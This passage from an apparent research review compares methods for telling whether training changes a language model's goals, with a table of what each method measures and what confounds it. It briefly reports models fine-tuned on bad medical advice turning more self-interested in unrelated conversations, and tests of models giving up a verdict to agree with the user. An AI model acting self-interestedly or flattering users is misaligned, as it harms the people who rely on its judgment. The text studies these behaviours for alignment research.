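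The method of Beigi and colleagues would still assign a positive reward to each copy's odd phrases, because they became more common during training. Finding out whether such a phrase is more than a habit would require testing whether the model favours it even when a plainer wording is more likely to lead to the right answer. Sullivan and Koller did not test this.

### How close these methods come to a goal

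The table lists what each method measures and something that could move the reading while the learner's goal stays the same.

| Source | What it measures | What else could change the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Bhatia and colleagues | Opinions that the model states when asked | A more neutral or agreeable style |
| Kaplan | What the model says it would do | Switching reasoning on or off |
| Beigi and colleagues | Which answers training made more likely | Habits that earn no reward |
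| Nghiem and colleagues | Movement of activations along trait directions | Harmless fine-tuning |

Some of the changes extend beyond the training data, as we would expect if the models' goals had changed. Liu and colleagues' models moved towards the favoured group's answers even on questions their training had not covered, though less strongly. In Kaplan's experiments, models trained on bad medical advice became more self-interested in conversations unrelated to medicine. Kaplan interprets this as a sign that the models' earlier safety training was eroded, not that they learned something new. If so, the models have lost a restraint, and we cannot tell from a lower aligned rate what they would pursue instead.

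To find that out, researchers would have to make models choose between things they might value, as Brown and Young did with coloured shapes, and check whether scores from some choices predict others. Huang and Cai partly did this. Their test sets sticking to a verdict against agreeing with the user, and they checked their predictions on stories they had held back. But they were predicting one checkpoint's behaviour from another's, and agreement with a user is only one of many things a model could value.
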